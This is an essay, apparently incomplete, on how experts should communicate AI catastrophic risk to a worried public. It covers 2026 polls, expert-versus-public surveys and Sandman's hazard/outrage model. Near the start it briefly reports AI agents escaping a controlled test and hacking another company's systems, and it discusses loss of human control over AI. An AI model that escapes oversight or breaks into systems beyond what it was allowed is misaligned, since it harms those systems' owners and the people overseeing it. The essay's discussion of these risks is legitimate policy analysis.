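# Should experts correct public concern about AI risk or engage with it? The ethics of risk communication

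## How worried is the public about AI, and how far does it differ from experts?

Risk communication is the exchange of information and judgements about a danger between those who assess or manage it and those exposed to it. Examples include a doctor explaining a side effect and a regulator holding a public meeting near a reactor. One of its oldest problems is what experts should do when the public is much more or much less afraid of something than they are. The problem is unusually severe for artificial intelligence (AI), because part of the dispute concerns catastrophic AI risk. This is the possibility that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control, up to human extinction. The risk of extinction is called existential risk.

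In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, revealed that AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. In September a researcher at Anthropic, a rival company, publicly resigned over fears that AI could wipe out humanity. Evan Hubinger, a scientist still at Anthropic, put the chance of this happening within a decade at more than 10%. The Straits Times carried the Reuters account of these events in *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. In the accompanying poll, 69% of Americans surveyed had followed the news that major AI companies were themselves calling for a slowdown. Experts disagree widely about estimates like Hubinger's, but many members of the public have now heard them.

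Suppose a schoolteacher who has read all this writes to an AI researcher at her local university. She is afraid that AI will kill her pupils before they grow old, and she adds that nobody ever asked her whether she wanted it built. The researcher thinks the danger is real but much smaller than she believes. The researcher could try to correct her, which means trying to bring her belief or her level of concern into line with an expert assessment. This would involve explaining why a break-in during a test is a long way from extinction, in the hope that she will worry less. The researcher could instead inform her, by setting out what happened, what various experts estimate and why they differ, and leave the conclusion to her, even if she ends up more frightened.

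Engagement means treating public concern as a possible source of reasons and letting it affect decisions as well as messages. The researcher would ask the teacher what troubles her most, might learn that the lack of consent bothers her as much as the danger, and would take that complaint to a body that makes decisions about AI. Mobilisation is communication meant to make people act politically. The teacher would receive a petition and her representative's address.

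A single letter could do several of these things, but the aims conflict. A writer might be tempted to leave out reassuring facts to get her to sign a petition, or alarming ones to calm her. Correction can also mean telling people to worry more, since an expert may find that they worry too little about something. The appropriate reply depends partly on what people like the teacher believe and whether experts believe something else.

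### The polls of 2026

A large majority of US adults want AI companies to be more careful, but a smaller share think AI is harming society, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by The Straits Times. The online poll of 1,277 adults ended on 20 September 2026 and had a margin of error of 3 percentage points. It found that 73% worried that AI companies are doing too little to keep their technology from seriously harming society. Slowing AI development would be a good thing according to 55% of respondents, and a bad thing according to 13%. Safe and responsible development was more important than staying ahead of the rest of the world for 73%, while 23% put staying ahead first. When asked about AI as a whole, 39% thought it was having a negative impact on society, 11% thought its impact was positive, and the remaining half were unsure or gave no answer.

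Other polls also found that people want AI to develop more slowly. In AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), published on 8 October, 64% said development was too fast. CBS News, in *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), summarised its September poll as showing that people want to slow development but not stop it, and that they are optimistic about scientific advances but worried about jobs. Support for a pause depends on the options offered, though. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 48% of the more than 2,000 adults in a September poll for Politico agreed that AI is now advanced enough to justify an outright pause. Quinnipiac University Poll, in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, offered four choices. Thirty per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems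 until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% chose slowing down. A middle option probably attracts some people who would otherwise endorse a pause.

Wording matters even more for questions about extinction. Quinnipiac asked whether people were concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, and 73% were (38% "very" and 35% "somewhat"). Politico asked how large the chance was. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey in which the magazine The Argument asked 3,008 registered voters whether AI was likely to make humanity extinct. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reports an older poll.

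| Reported by | Date of poll | What respondents endorsed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | May 2023 (published) | AI could threaten civilisation | 61% |
| Jain | 29 May to 3 June 2026 | Human extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| Landymore | September 2026 | At least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | about two thirds |
| Landymore | September 2026 | "Almost certain" that it could | 17% |
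| Quinnipiac University Poll | 30 September 2026 (published) | Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

These results are compatible. Someone who gives extinction a 2% chance can sincerely say that AI could threaten human survival and that this is concerning, and so can Hubinger, who puts the chance above 10%. The high numbers therefore show how many people think the possibility is worth worrying about, not that three quarters of Americans expect it. The 27% figure is the closest in the table to a measure of expectation, and that survey predates the summer's incidents.

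The gap between the parties varies with how strong a statement pollsters put to people. In the Politico poll, 70% of those who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Donald Trump's voters saw at least a moderate chance of AI destroying humanity. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans call the risks of AI "very serious".

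It is hard to tell whether public worry has grown, because few pollsters repeat a question. Quinnipiac has, and Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that 55% expected more harm than good from AI in their daily lives in March 2026, up 11 points in a year. By the end of September the figure was 53%, little changed after a summer of escaped agents and resignations. The Reuters/Ipsos figure for a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, a change within the margin of error. Gallup (2026) found that 27% trust businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. In Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025), 67% said in August 2025 that AI will have unpredictable consequences which people will ultimately be unable to control. The public's fear of catastrophe therefore predates the warnings of September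 2026, though they may have sharpened it.

AI's first appearance in the top ten of a widely reported yearly survey of Americans' fears, run by Chapman University in California, is not evidence that fear of AI has risen. *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, from the Greek news site Gazzetta, notes that the researchers had never before included questions specifically about AI, though Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* presented AI as climbing the chart. The researchers interviewed 1,221 adults from 7 to 21 April 2026, and the results came out in October. AI harming the political process ranked third, with 51.9% afraid or very afraid, only slightly ahead of AI hurting the economy, which ranked seventh at 49.7%. Between them was the fear that a loved one would become seriously ill, at 51.8%. Corrupt government officials remained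 the leading fear, at 61.1%.

Zhang and Johnson's *AI becomes a top global concern* describes a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by Public First, a British research firm. People in rich countries were generally the most pessimistic about whether AI will make society better or worse, especially in the United States and Canada. Nigerians were the most hopeful, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. Loss of human control, misuse and job losses were among the most common fears. In Britain, ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* reports research by King's College London in which 41% were afraid of AI, while 24% agreed that it was positive for humanity and 39% disagreed. Seven in ten worried about its economic effects, and two thirds wanted close regulation of AI companies even if that slows development. ITPro does not give the sample size or dates, so the British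 figures are only a rough indication.

### The same questions put to experts

Two studies put the same questions to the public and to experts. Comparing a public poll with a famous scientist's remarks shows little about how the two groups differ, because the scientist may not be typical of experts.

For the Pew Research Center report *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October of that year. They drew the experts from authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, some of them about policy, social science or ethics, and kept those who lived in the United States and confirmed that their work related to AI. The experts therefore include people who study AI's effects as well as people who build it. Pew weighted the public's answers to represent the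 US adult population. Nobody knows the make-up of the AI profession, so Pew left the experts' answers unweighted, and they represent only those who replied.

The experts were much more positive about AI than the public. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. About half of the public (51%) felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 15% of the experts. Jobs account for part of this difference. Fewer jobs overall were expected by 64% of the public and 39% of the experts, and 56% of the public and 25% of the experts were extremely or very concerned about job loss. More of the public (57%) than the experts (37%) also worried about people losing connection with one another.

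On other questions, experts were as worried as the public or more so. Some 66% of the public and 70% of the experts were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, and 55% of each group were highly concerned about biased decisions. Experts were nearly twice as likely as the public to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers (62% against 33%). Both groups feared lax regulation more than excessive regulation, in similar proportions. The experts in Pew's sample were therefore mostly hopeful about AI but dissatisfied with how governments oversee it. Six in ten of those at universities also had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those who worked in business.

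Pew's main comparisons concern everyday and economic effects. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) covers catastrophe as well. The study has since passed peer review and appeared in *AI & Society* as *Charting the AI perception gap* (2026). The researchers surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academics, two thirds of whom were in Germany. Each participant rated 15 scenarios drawn at random from a list of 71, all beginning "In 10 years, AI…". They judged how likely each development was, how risky for them personally, how useful, and whether it would be good or bad. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100, where a likelihood of −100 means the development will not happen.

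Averaged over all scenarios, the academics saw less risk than the public (19 against 35) and more benefit (15 against −5). Both groups rated the overall value of these futures below zero, the academics only slightly (−4) and the public more so (−20).

| "In 10 years, AI…" | Expected likelihood, experts | Expected likelihood, public |
|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | +18 |
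| leads to personal loneliness | −22 | +26 |
| divides society | +44 | +42 |
| destroys many jobs | +57 | +46 |
| supervises our behaviour in public | +71 | +55 |
| independently writes news | +81 | +56 |
| prefers certain groups of people | +67 | +13 |
| is misused by criminals | +91 | +68 |

The public was far more inclined than the academics to believe in extinction and loss of control. It was less inclined to believe in criminal misuse, surveillance, biased treatment and machine-written news, and it also rated those four as less risky than the academics did. On this evidence, experts who wanted to correct the public would have to reassure people about extinction and loss of control while alarming them about the other four.

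The row on jobs is probably consistent with Pew's finding that the public was more pessimistic about jobs than experts were. Pew asked whether there would be fewer jobs in total. The academics in the German study expected AI to destroy many jobs but also to create many (+16, compared with the public's average of −31), and someone who expects both need not expect a net loss. The academics also rated the destruction of many jobs as roughly neutral in value (+3), while the public rated it as clearly bad (−34). On this scenario, the two groups disagree less about whether AI will destroy many jobs than about how bad that would be.

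The exact figures should be treated with caution. Brauner and colleagues recruited the academics through their own contacts, through published email addresses and by asking people to forward the invitation. Of the 119 academics, 62 described their own expertise as "basic knowledge" or "well-informed" rather than choosing either of the two higher levels. Each participant rated 15 scenarios, so any given scenario was rated by only about 25 academics, compared with more than 230 members of the public. Both studies also predate the incidents of 2026 and the companies' calls for a slowdown, and expert opinion may have changed since.

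The comparison is also harder to interpret because the public's averages bunch towards the middle of the scale, whatever the topic. When asked whether AI destroying humanity would be good or bad, the academics averaged −81 and the public −43. (Brauner and colleagues write that the public was more negative on this point, but the averages in their appendix show the opposite.) Some members of the public probably clicked near the middle or did not take the item seriously, since it is hard to believe that ordinary Germans find extinction only half as bad as academics do. The same habit would raise the public's average likelihood rating for extinction and lower its rating for criminal misuse, which would produce some of the pattern in the table without any real difference in belief. Even without any correction for this, the public's rating of −20 means that the average respondent thought extinction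 within ten years more unlikely than likely.

The results for loss of control and loneliness are better evidence of a real disagreement. On both, the two groups' averages fall on opposite sides of zero, and a preference for answers near the middle of the scale can move an average toward zero but not past it.

Brauner and colleagues also report that the two groups weigh risk differently. When they predicted each person's overall verdict on AI from the risk and benefit that person saw in it, benefit counted about three times as much as risk among the academics and about twice as much among the public. But when they repeated the analysis across the 71 scenarios instead of across people, risk carried almost the same weight in both groups (−0.48 and −0.50). It is plausible that experts discount risk, but the result depends on whether the analysis is done across people or scenarios.

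### Concern, salience and readiness to act

The figures so far record what people say when a pollster asks about AI. They don't measure salience, which is how highly a person ranks an issue against others. In the survey that Jain reports, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, and 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two, which leaves only about 2% who thought extinction likely and did put it there. That is about 7% of those who thought extinction likely, hardly more than the 6% among all voters. Rounding makes the 7% imprecise, but thinking extinction likely seems to have had almost no effect on whether a voter treated AI as a leading issue.

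One reading is that such people do not really believe it, and that it is easy to answer "likely" in a survey. Jain suggests instead that the danger stays theoretical while people see no effect in their own lives, and that opinion can move very fast once that changes. He compares it with abortion in the United States, where polls gave little warning of how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected the right to abortion, would hurt Republicans in 2022. People may also rank issues partly by whether they think anything can be done, so a voter who sees no candidate offering to prevent extinction has little reason to list it. The survey cannot separate these explanations, and they call for different replies to the worried teacher. If she does not really hold the fear she reported, there is little to correct, but if she is silent because she feels powerless, a calming letter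 does not address the problem.

The priority people give AI also varies between surveys. In Public First's survey, just over a third of respondents placed AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. That question was about the future and allowed several concerns, while The Argument's allowed two issues. People may also weigh nearer harms differently from extinction. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out of work* (2026) reports that 53% had this fear in June, with fairly similar rates across age, gender and education. Experiments on messages, rather than opinion polls, are needed to measure how far such harms make people readier to respond to warnings about AI.

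The US midterm elections of November 2026 gave the clearest evidence so far that the public is ready to act on its worries about AI. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that opposition to data centres, the large computing sites that run AI, helped shape key races, and that well-funded groups favouring faster AI development struggled to turn their money into victories. Large majorities of voters in exit polls opposed building data centres in their own community, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Voters also approved 40 of 41 ballot measures limiting construction, according to a group of survey researchers in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026).

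Those researchers had also asked 1,000 adults in August why they felt as they did. Environmental damage came up in 28% of the answers, quality of life in 15%, broad distrust of AI and its industry in 13%, and utility bills in 10%. Opponents of data centres were also more likely to intend to vote for Democrats, even after allowing for party and ideology, though this correlation cannot show that the issue changed their votes. So people acted where the harm was local and they could vote to stop it. No ballot measure addressed the risk of losing control of AI, and most of those who voted against a data centre were probably thinking about water, noise and the price of electricity.

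## What is the difference between hazard and outrage, and does it fit AI?

In November 2026 voters acted against data centres, although losing control of AI would be far worse than anything a data centre does to its neighbours. Officials responsible for reactors, factories and waste sites have long faced the same mismatch between how harmful a danger is and how much it upsets people. Peter Sandman, an American consultant on risk communication, explains the mismatch by dividing every risk into hazard and outrage. Hazard is the physical harm that experts expect. Outrage is everything else the public counts as part of the risk, such as unfairness, lack of consent and distrust of those in charge. When Sandman proposed the distinction in 1987, many of the people he advised had already tried to settle disputes over risk with better information.

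### From getting the numbers right to making partners

In *Risk Perception and Communication Unplugged* (1995), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff sorted twenty years of risk communication into stages. At each stage, practitioners believed that one more thing would be enough. He admitted that his history was speculative, since nobody had documented the field systematically. He expected new industries to go through the same stages, because intelligent people naturally make the early mistakes.

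Risk managers began by trying to get the numbers right and make their technology safe. They saw no reason to talk about it, and often this caused no trouble. But when a danger became controversial, their earlier silence looked like concealment. They then released the numbers, often as analysts had produced them. Most people understood little of them, and the figures also depended on value judgments. Suppose one danger kills 100 people who would each have lived another 10 years, and another kills 50 who would each have lived another 60. The first is twice as bad if we count deaths, but the second is three times as bad if we count lost years (3,000 against 1,000), and data can't settle which count is right.

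The next idea was to explain the numbers. Doing this well takes research, because people need only the facts that bear on their decision. Fischhoff cites Jon Merz's finding that only a few of the many possible side effects of surgery to clear a neck artery would change a rational patient's choice. Some people also care more about how a harm would come about than about how probable it is. Fischhoff and his colleagues therefore map how scientists think a danger arises, interview the public about the same process, and write messages to fill the gaps in the public's understanding.

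Telling and explaining both tend to rest on the deficit model, which assumes that the public disagrees with experts because it lacks knowledge and that more information will remove the disagreement. In *Risk = Hazard + Outrage*, Sandman (1994) calls this "the liberal's answer", as opposed to the conservative's answer that the public is stupid. In his main book, *Responding to Community Outrage*, Sandman (1993) tells officials that no slide show will satisfy 300 angry citizens in a school gymnasium. He asks the reader to imagine a scientist who persuades an audience that broccoli causes more cancer than dioxin, an industrial pollutant. The audience would still want the government to regulate dioxin rather than broccoli. Sandman concludes that the audience's mistake about the hazard was never the real problem.

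The thought experiment proves less than he claims. Broccoli is food and dioxin is a pollutant nobody wants, so a calm audience could give the same answer. As Fischhoff points out, people have no reason to accept even a small risk if they could avoid it and it brings them no benefit. Explanation can also work better than the slide-show remark implies. *Communications to Reduce Risk Underestimation and Overestimation*, a 1998 study of 1,402 homeowners, found that some ways of presenting the size of a risk helped people judge it even when they were outraged. The deficit model is a poor general theory of why the public disagrees with experts, but some people do disagree because they lack information.

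When explanation failed, communicators compared the new danger with ones people already accepted, such as driving. These comparisons tend to annoy people, because the speaker usually picks them to win the argument and they leave out the benefits people get from taking the risk. Communicators then began to discuss benefits and compensation. This made framing important, meaning the choice of which true facts to present and how to word them. Fischhoff notes that people may reject a payment described as a "sure loss" but accept the same payment as an "insurance premium". Organisations also trained their staff in courtesy, which matters because people who feel disrespected suspect they will be excluded from the decision.

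The last belief on Fischhoff's list was that the public should be a partner. Residents may know better than an engineer whether their neighbours would follow an evacuation plan, and some want to be included in the decision. Asking them early is a form of engagement, because their concerns can affect what the experts study and decide. Fischhoff adds partnership to the earlier skills, since partners still need accurate numbers. He hopes it will lead to "fewer, but better conflicts", and expects some conflict to remain because some projects do leave the people near them worse off.

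### Sandman's two halves of risk

Risk assessors multiply how bad an event would be by how likely it is. *Risk Communication* (Sandman, 1987) compares two dangers. One kills 50 people a year, scattered across the country. The other has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone in a neighbourhood of 5,000 at some point in the next decade. The expected deaths from the second are 0.1 × 5,000 = 500 over ten years, or 50 a year, so an assessor scores the two equally. Sandman thinks society would probably accept the scattered deaths and would certainly refuse the threat to the neighbourhood. He calls what the assessor calculates "hazard" and everything else the public counts as part of risk "outrage", and writes Risk = Hazard + Outrage.

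New Jersey's experience with radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, shows that outrage does not always match hazard. Officials estimated that in 30% of homes in the north of the state, radon gave occupants a lifetime lung cancer risk of 1 to 3 in 100, yet they struggled to get people to buy a $20 test. When the state tried to move barrels of soil contaminated by an old paint factory to a quarry in the town of Vernon, hundreds of residents pledged to lie down in front of the trucks. Radiation in the quarry would have been about the same as in the average Vernon basement. Sandman says the residents understood this. They objected because the state was imposing the soil on them, whereas nobody had put the radon in their basements.

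Sandman insists that such reactions are not mistakes about risk. Voluntariness, control and fairness are, in his words, "intrinsic parts of what we mean by risk". Sandman (1991), in *Seven Conclusions about Hazard and Outrage*, adds that outrage is no mere distraction from hazard and that both are legitimate. His rule of thumb is that experts are usually right about hazard and the public is usually right about outrage. (Whether anger and dread can themselves reveal moral truths is a separate question.)

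People with legitimate outrage often express it to officials as a doubtful claim about hazard. Suppose a company plans an incinerator in secret and ignores the neighbours' calls. The law gives the neighbours little chance to object to secrecy or rudeness, so they argue that the incinerator will make their families ill, and in time they come to believe it. The company responds with health data, which doesn't address how it treated them. Fischhoff makes the same observation about people who discover that being "disgruntled does not have legal standing". The teacher who wrote to an AI researcher may be in a similar position. She feared for her pupils and also complained that nobody had asked her, and a reply about probabilities would address only the fear.

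### How good is the evidence?

Sandman puts the correlation between how many people a danger kills and how much it upsets the public at about 0.2. Squaring the correlation shows that a straight-line prediction based on deaths accounts for about 4% of the variation in upset. If both measures follow a bell curve and someone picks two dangers at random, the deadlier one will also be the more upsetting about 56% of the time.

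The data behind the 0.2 are thin. Sandman's book has no footnotes, and the closest it comes to a source is *Unfinished Business*, a 1987 study in which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) assessed the problems it was responsible for. Sandman reports that the correlations between health effects, ecological effects, economic effects and public concern were all very low. According to Ann Bostrom's *Risk Perceptions*, the agency's experts put indoor radon and workers' exposure to chemicals at the top of 31 environmental problems, while opinion polls from about the same time put chemical waste and water pollution first. This comparison is between expert rankings and poll rankings, and it does not use death counts.

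*Rating the Risks* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1979) did use estimates of deaths and found a much closer relationship. Experts and three groups of lay people rated the riskiness of 30 activities and technologies, including surgery, handguns and nuclear power, and the study had death estimates for 25 of them. The correlation between rated risk and deaths was 0.92 for the experts and between 0.50 and 0.62 for the lay groups. Squaring the lay figures gives 25% to 38%, well above Sandman's 4%. The difference may be because these participants judged how risky something was, not how upsetting. The EPA's list also contained only environmental problems, which probably differ less in deadliness than handguns and home appliances do, and a narrow range tends to lower a correlation.

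The lay people's own estimates of deaths in ordinary and disastrous years also helped to predict their risk ratings, as did how much they dreaded an activity and how likely they thought an accident was to be fatal. People seem to consider deaths along with other factors, so Sandman's statement that the public "ignores hazard" is too strong.

Experiments give better support to the idea that outrage changes how people see hazard. In *Hazard Versus Outrage*, Sandman summarises one he ran with three colleagues, using invented news stories about a spill. Readers' view of how serious the spill was depended more on how the responsible agency treated the neighbourhood than on a 100,000-fold difference in the spill's severity. Extra technical detail had no effect. But the agency's behaviour did not significantly change what readers said they would do about the spill, so outrage at a news story may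 not lead to action. Sandman says his conviction rests on two decades of consulting and "a scant handful" of studies. Most of his examples are anonymous to protect his clients, so outsiders cannot check them.

### What the communicator is supposed to do

Sandman uses hazard and outrage to sort the work of risk communication into four tasks.

| Hazard | Outrage | Task | Sandman's slogan |
|---|---|---|---|
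| High | Low | Precaution advocacy | "Watch out!" |
| Low | High | Outrage management | "Calm down." |
| High | High | Crisis communication | "We'll get through this together." |
| Intermediate | Intermediate | Dialogue, in what he calls the "sweet spot" | "And what do you think?" |

Precaution advocacy and outrage management both aim to correct concern by bringing it into line with an expert's view of the hazard, but they require opposite messages. Sandman began his career helping environmental groups arouse concern and later advised companies on reducing it. He says he tries not to do both on the same issue at once, which he jokes "counts as ethics" among consultants.

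Sandman (1998), in a summary also called *Risk = Hazard + Outrage*, recommends six strategies for managing outrage. One is to take a middle position rather than an extreme one, such as claiming that there is no danger at all. Another is to admit past misconduct. Sandman recalls an Exxon exhibition about the company's environmental record that left out the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, and visitors murmured about little else. A third is to admit current problems. When neighbours of a Texas chemical plant complained about routine emissions, the manager pointed to a tank of chlorine and told them it was what kept him awake, because an accident there could destroy half the town. The plant went on to store less chlorine, and the neighbours worried less about the emissions.

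Another strategy is to give credit for improvements to others, such as the campaigners who demanded them. Organisations should also share control or make themselves accountable. A company looking for a factory site might promise in writing not to build without the town's agreement, and pay for the town to hire its own expert. Finally, communicators should raise concerns that people feel but have not voiced. When medical waste washed up on Rhode Island's beaches, the state's health commissioner called it disgusting and unacceptable while explaining that the health risk was essentially zero. Residents then began to ask how much he planned to spend on the problem.

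The strategies aim to correct public concern, but several do so by engaging with it. A veto gives a town power over the decision, and the Texas neighbours ended up with less chlorine nearby. An organisation can use other strategies, such as admitting an old scandal, without changing anything it does.

### Loss of control, component by component

*Twelve Principal Outrage Components* (Sandman, 1991) lists twelve pairs of features. In each pair, the "safe" feature keeps outrage low and the "risky" one raises it. The table applies these pairs to the possibility that people lose the ability to correct or shut down advanced AI systems.

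| "Safe" / "risky" | Loss of control over advanced AI | Side |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary / coerced | People can refuse to use a chatbot but cannot opt out of what other people's AI does. | Risky |
| Natural / industrial | Companies build the systems. | Risky |
| Familiar / exotic | Many people use AI every day, but nobody has lived through a loss of control. | Mixed |
| Not memorable / memorable | Films supplied the images, and in 2026 escaped agents supplied a real event. | Risky |
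| Not dreaded / dreaded | The worst outcome includes the death of one's children. | Risky |
| Chronic / catastrophic | In the extinction scenario, everyone dies. | Risky |
| Knowable / unknowable | Experts disagree widely, and the public might not notice control slipping away. | Risky |
| Individually controlled / controlled by others | A few companies and governments make the decisions. | Risky |
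| Fair / unfair | Everyone bears the danger, while developers and investors take much of the profit. | Risky |
| Morally irrelevant / morally relevant | Developers stake the lives of people who have not agreed to it. | Risky |
| Trustworthy / untrustworthy sources | Few Americans trust businesses to use AI responsibly, as Gallup found. | Risky |
| Responsive / unresponsive process | Nobody has asked the public for permission. | Risky |

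Some of these verdicts are less clear-cut than they appear in the table. Extinction would kill the developers too, so everyone shares that danger equally, and any unfairness lies in who profits and who decides. AI risk scores high on memorability partly because of fiction. Sandman noticed the same thing about biotechnology. People pictured its dangers mostly from bad films, and he did not claim to know whether those dangers were real.

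Expert disagreement probably matters more for AI than for most dangers. Sandman describes a Carnegie Mellon study in which some participants read that all experts rated the danger of power lines at 7 out of 10. Participants who read that half the experts said 7 and half said 3 were more frightened, although the average rating was lower. He suggests they concluded that the experts did not know what they were doing and that the true figure might be 14. If people react to AI the same way, a public debate between a confident optimist and a confident pessimist could alarm them more than the pessimist would alone.

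Sandman's model predicts high outrage about loss of control because eleven of the twelve components are on the risky side. The prediction would be the same whatever the true hazard, since almost nothing in the table depends on how likely the event is. Whether the chance of catastrophe were one in ten or one in ten million, companies would still be building the systems and nobody would have asked the teacher. So an expert cannot treat public outrage as evidence that the danger is small.

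Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, makes the point exact. The odds that the hazard is large, after one observes outrage, equal the earlier odds multiplied by

P(outrage | large hazard) ÷ P(outrage | small hazard).

If outrage is about equally likely in both cases, the ratio is close to 1 and the odds barely change. Distrust may be a partial exception. A company that conceals its mistakes is probably also worse at preventing accidents, so people who distrust it for good reason have learned something about the hazard.

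### Does the prediction hold?

The polls of 2026 only partly support the prediction. Most Americans say they are concerned about AI's threat to human survival, but few rank AI among their leading issues, even among those who think extinction likely. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) observed that messages about extinction had not produced sustained mobilisation. A few months before the summer's incidents, *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2026) described a public that had started using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties and had stopped discussing the end of the world. That looks like the effect of familiarity, the one component of outrage on which AI was not clearly on the risky side.

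Data centres are a harder case for the model. They are industrial, and other people decide where to put them, but their noise and water use are chronic, easy to understand and not especially dreadful. They fall on the risky side of fewer components than extinction does, yet they moved voters, which counting components cannot explain. A second list of eight components in Sandman's book includes the delay before harm appears and the opportunity for collective action. These may matter more for AI than some of the main twelve, since residents can vote against a nearby data centre as soon as next month.

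Part of the trouble is that the components of outrage describe the danger rather than the people facing it. In *Outrage versus moral panic*, Sandman discusses scoring each component on a ten-point scale. He says this shows how prone to outrage a situation is, which is different from asking people how outraged they are. His view that apathy is the normal human response to any given risk also fits the evidence on extinction. But a model that predicts outrage from the components and apathy from human nature can fit almost any poll result.

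### When the hazard is what people dispute

The more serious difficulty is that the map of tasks is useful only to someone who already knows how large the hazard is. The teacher is plainly upset, but the researcher can't tell from her state of mind whether to say "Calm down" or "We'll get through this together". Sandman says that honest people often disagree about whether a situation calls for alarm or reassurance, and that he has no expertise to settle it. His 1993 book assumes that the hazard is low and the reader wants to calm people down, and he warns that it contains practically nothing for the opposite case.

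AI experts disagree about which case they are in. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reviewed by Huntington (2026) under the same title, claims in its subtitle that superhuman AI "would kill us all". In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport takes a position at the other extreme. He dismisses the hazard that frightens the teacher, but he accuses AI companies of reckless experiments and wants outside intervention. His position shows that an expert can be outraged without believing in the catastrophic hazard.

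Outrage management may be the wrong task even for a researcher who puts the danger well below the teacher's estimate, because the hazard, as Sandman defines it, could still be high. If the researcher thinks there is a 1% chance of extinction within ten years, the expected deaths are 0.01 × 8 billion = 80 million, or 8 million a year. Sandman's figure for deaths from smoking in the United States is 350,000 a year. Extinction from AI would be a smaller hazard than that only if its probability were below about 1 in 23,000 a year. People who regard the whole idea as fantasy can say the probability is that low. Anyone who considers the danger real but unlikely is probably dealing with a high hazard and shouldn't tell the teacher to calm down, though there may still be good reason to tell her that her estimate is too high.

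A critic could object that multiplying a guess by eight billion only produces a larger guess. Sandman would sympathise, since he describes the analysis of rare accidents as a branch of metaphysics, in which experts estimate the frequency of an event that has never happened by multiplying estimates for other events that have never happened. But if the estimate is that unreliable, it can't show that the hazard is low either. The researcher can still act on the parts of the teacher's complaint that don't depend on the estimate. Her objection that nobody asked her is equally valid whether the risk is 1% or 10%, and the researcher can take it to people with power over AI without first resolving the dispute about extinction.

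The formula can't be used to calculate risk. For technical people, Sandman jokingly restates the plus sign as R = f(H, O), which means only that risk depends in some way on hazard and outrage. Nobody has specified the function, and expected deaths and unfairness have no common unit that would let us add them. The choice of function matters most when someone believes the hazard is zero, because outrage alone would still make a risk if the two were added but not if they were multiplied.

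In *Revisiting the Sandman Outrage Model*, George Gruetzmacher prefers to multiply hazard and outrage instead of adding them. He also renames Sandman's hazard "objective risk" and the combined total "perceived risk", and traces six of the twelve components of outrage to bias, including dread and the difference between chronic and catastrophic harm. Sandman had explicitly rejected the idea that hazard is the real risk and outrage merely a perception, and he regards the extra weight people give to catastrophes as a shared social value. The disagreement matters for AI because a communicator who treats fear of catastrophe as a bias has already decided that it needs correcting.

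Sarah Warwick's *Public Perception of AI is a Signal* applies Sandman's work to AI for communication professionals. She stresses that the risks are real and fall unevenly, and she wants organisations to remain accountable, but she also advises them to "manage perception". A company could follow that advice and ignore the rest of what she says.

### Can a company lower outrage without changing?

In 1987 Sandman wrote that some managers wanted his help even when the hazard was serious, hoping that clever communication could replace managing the risk. He replied that this seldom works, because companies and agencies usually cannot reduce outrage much until they change themselves. The components of outrage give him some support. In *Calm Down*, a chapter of an online textbook, ten of the twelve are features of the danger itself and only two concern how people communicate about it. For example,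 an AI company cannot make the risk of losing control of AI voluntary by communicating better about it.

But some of Sandman's own examples count against him. When electricity companies offered to measure the magnetic fields in customers' homes, almost everyone who accepted became less worried, even where the readings were comparatively high. He also reports that people who watched a video about sheltering from a chemical accident then thought such an accident was less likely. These methods were honest, and the customers learned something true, but the examples show that concern can fall while the hazard stays the same, which is dangerous unless the hazard is small.

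Sandman explains this by comparing worry to a niche in an ecosystem. Once someone responsible is visibly worrying about a danger, everyone else feels free to stop. This suggests that an AI company could reassure the public by announcing how frightened it is. The AI companies that called for a slowdown in September 2026 may have reassured some people and alarmed others, who heard the builders themselves say that the danger was serious. Whether such a company deserves the trust it gains depends on whether it actually slows down and on what it lets outsiders check.

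## When the public fears what experts do not, is it mistaken or judging by other values?

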